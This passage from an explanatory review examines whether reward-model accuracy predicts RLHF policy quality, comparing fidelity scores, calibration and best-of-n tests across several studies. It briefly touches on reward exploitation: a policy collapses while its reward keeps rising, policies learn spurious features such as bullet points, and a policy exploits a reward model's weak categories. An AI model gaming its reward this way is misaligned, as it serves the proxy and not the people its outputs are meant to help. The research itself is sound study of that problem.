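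The policies also differed. Wen and colleagues used one, built on the same model as their reward models, while Shang and colleagues used four from three families. Razin and colleagues had already shown that the best reward model depends on the policy. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The experiment with 13 public reward models is closer to the decision a developer makes when choosing among them.

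### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model that writes out its reasoning offers another way to see why equal accuracy can lead to unequal policies. Lai and colleagues compared two such generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
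| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right for the wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right for the wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right for the wrong reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Policy during training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer watching only that curve would have missed the collapse. It appeared in regular tests of the policy on general tasks, science and mathematics, code, and instruction following.

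The measure of wrong reasons uses a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, the language model Gemini 3 Pro combined the written reviews of several human annotators into one explanation. For the other two benchmarks, it was given the correct label and wrote the explanation. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether the reward model's reasoning covered the points that decide the comparison. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the better reply is the one that offers sympathy. The reward model correctly prefers that reply, but because of its bullet points, so a policy trained on such judgements would learn to write bullet points.

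They combine accuracy and reasons into a fidelity score:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct choices made for the wrong reasons).

On HelpSteer3, this gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across the reward models used for training, fidelity correlated with the policies' average test results at 0.92 to 0.96 (Pearson), while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of that contrast comes from the run that collapsed. Lai and colleagues list the policy averages for six other reward models, and recalculating the correlations from these alone gives a different impression:

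| Benchmark | Accuracy, as reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, as reported | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Developers most want to avoid a collapse, so predicting one is valuable, but a single collapse is little evidence that fidelity would predict the next.

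Lai and colleagues also trained reward models for fidelity, rewarding them only when both the choice and the reasoning passed the check, and compared them with models rewarded for correct choices alone. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on every benchmark, but the policies averaged 59.7 with the fidelity-trained model and 57.6 with the model rewarded for choices alone. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which differ in many ways.

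In one result that points the other way, training Qwen3-14B on correct choices alone raised its share of wrong reasons by 7 to 9 points on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with it was no worse than the one trained with the original model (59.4 against 59.1). The measure also depends heavily on what Gemini 3 Pro treats as a good reason. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid justifications, but consider this a minor problem in practice because strong models rarely fail the check.

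In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 split annotators' written explanations into short separate points, then measured what share of these points a model's own list of reasons recovered. Each of the model's reasons could match only one human point, so a single vague reason couldn't earn credit for several. Among 19 language models, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were similarly accurate, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% less of the human reasoning. The best models recovered only about 40%. Changing the language model that did the matching hardly changed the scores.

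Training a reward model on both reasons and choices improved the resulting policy's creative writing score by 7% on Arena Hard v2, a test of chat models. This supports the general idea, but neither measure applies to a standard reward model, which returns a number without reasons.

### Benchmarks checked against policies

Some benchmark builders now test whether their benchmarks' scores predict policy quality. Malik and colleagues did this for RewardBench 2, testing far more reward models with best-of-n sampling than with policy gradient training. Lai and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-n performance but often failed to predict policy quality after RLHF.

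Ma and colleagues report that Personalized RewardBench predicted policy quality better than earlier benchmarks of personal preference, in both best-of-n sampling and policy gradient training. They judged the policies by how well responses met each user's stated criteria. This gave the benchmark an advantage, because the same kind of criteria separate its chosen and rejected responses. The result is still useful to a developer who wants personalised responses, because it suggests testing a reward model on the qualities the policy will need. It doesn't show that the benchmark would predict general helpfulness or mathematical ability.

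### What accuracy can still predict

These experiments may set too high a standard for accuracy. Developers may not need it to pick the best of several good reward models if it reliably rejects bad ones. Even the study by Chen and colleagues supports using accuracy to reject bad models, because its best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from those near 50%.

Correlations also shrink when the candidates are alike. If accuracy and policy quality have a correlation r over a wide range of reward models, and a developer's shortlist has only a fraction k of that spread in accuracy, the correlation within the shortlist is

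kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²),

assuming a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout. With r = 0.75 and a shortlist a third as spread out, it falls to 0.35. Accuracy could then be a good filter and a poor tie-breaker at the same time. The reward models that Lai and colleagues used for policy training all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so a weak correlation there was to be expected.

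This reply doesn't fully explain the results of Shang and colleagues, who deliberately chose reward models with a wide range of scores. But all 13 were finished models, so the study provides little evidence about how well accuracy would identify a broken one.

The case for using accuracy to choose a reward model is strongest for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores and leaves the policy unchanged. Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both found a clearer relationship between accuracy and downstream performance there. For policy gradient training, a reward model that scores 55% where others score 70% is probably not worth trying, but a lead of 2 or 3 points is a weak reason to choose one model over another.

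### Supplements to accuracy

Wen and colleagues compared several alternatives to pairwise accuracy using the same ten reward models, which makes their results the easiest to set side by side. Most of these measures used five responses per prompt instead of two. The values are Spearman correlations with the share of possible gain:

| Measure | Best-of-n | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
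| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation with the gold ranking | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-five test | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Going from two responses per prompt to five raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.03, less than the 0.04 to 0.05 variation among the two-response values. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the dataset grew. Ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. In simulations with noisy labelers and a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses still helped best-of-n sampling, with quickly diminishing returns on small budgets, but made no significant difference to policy gradient training.

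In a best-of-n test, the reward model picks the best of several responses and the gold reward scores its choice. The test predicted results slightly better than pairwise accuracy did, but no better than other measures that used five responses. Its main advantage is that it needs no policy training. Like accuracy, it can't detect low reward variance.

Theory favours also measuring a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses, but the experimental results are mixed. When Wen and colleagues built validation pairs from those responses, the correlation was 0.65 for policy gradient training and 0.64 for best-of-n sampling, compared with 0.61 and 0.75 for the original RewardBench pairs. Pairs written by three other language models gave values between 0.53 and 0.70. Razin and colleagues found a negative correlation, but it is hard to generalise from because their set of reward models was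 unusual. Pairs built from the policy's own responses are probably still worth collecting, since they can reveal that a reward model does well only on other models' writing, but they need new labels.

**Worst-category accuracy.** A developer might judge a reward model by its weakest category, reasoning that a policy will exploit whatever the reward model judges badly. None of these experiments tested this. The closest evidence is the comparison of RewardBench categories. It suggests that a low mathematics score is a useful warning for best-of-n sampling on mathematics, but much less useful for policy gradient training. The lowest of several scores is also biased downwards. If a reward model's true accuracy is 70% in each of five categories, and each category is tested on 200 pairs, its lowest score will average about 66%.

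A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the pairs for which its score margins imply an 80% preference. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that tests of reward models should take calibration into account. In the experiment with flipped labels, however, calibration error had almost no relationship with policy quality. A model that gives every pair a 50% preference is uninformative but perfectly calibrated on balanced data. Calibration is more useful for other purposes, such as deciding which pairs to send to human labelers.

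The most direct check is to train the policy briefly with each candidate reward model and have people, or a judge unrelated to the reward model, compare the results. Lee and colleagues conclude from their reversal that a reward model's usefulness ultimately has to be assessed through policy training and human evaluation.

None of these studies measured how well a short run predicts a full one, and the early leaders in the experiments by Razin and colleagues did not always stay ahead. Developers should therefore compare the policies at several points and continue the best two or three for longer. They also need enough judgements to detect a difference. If people prefer one policy's responses 59% of the time, as in the comparison of summaries, about 240 independent judgements give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true preference is 55%, the same chance takes nearly 800.
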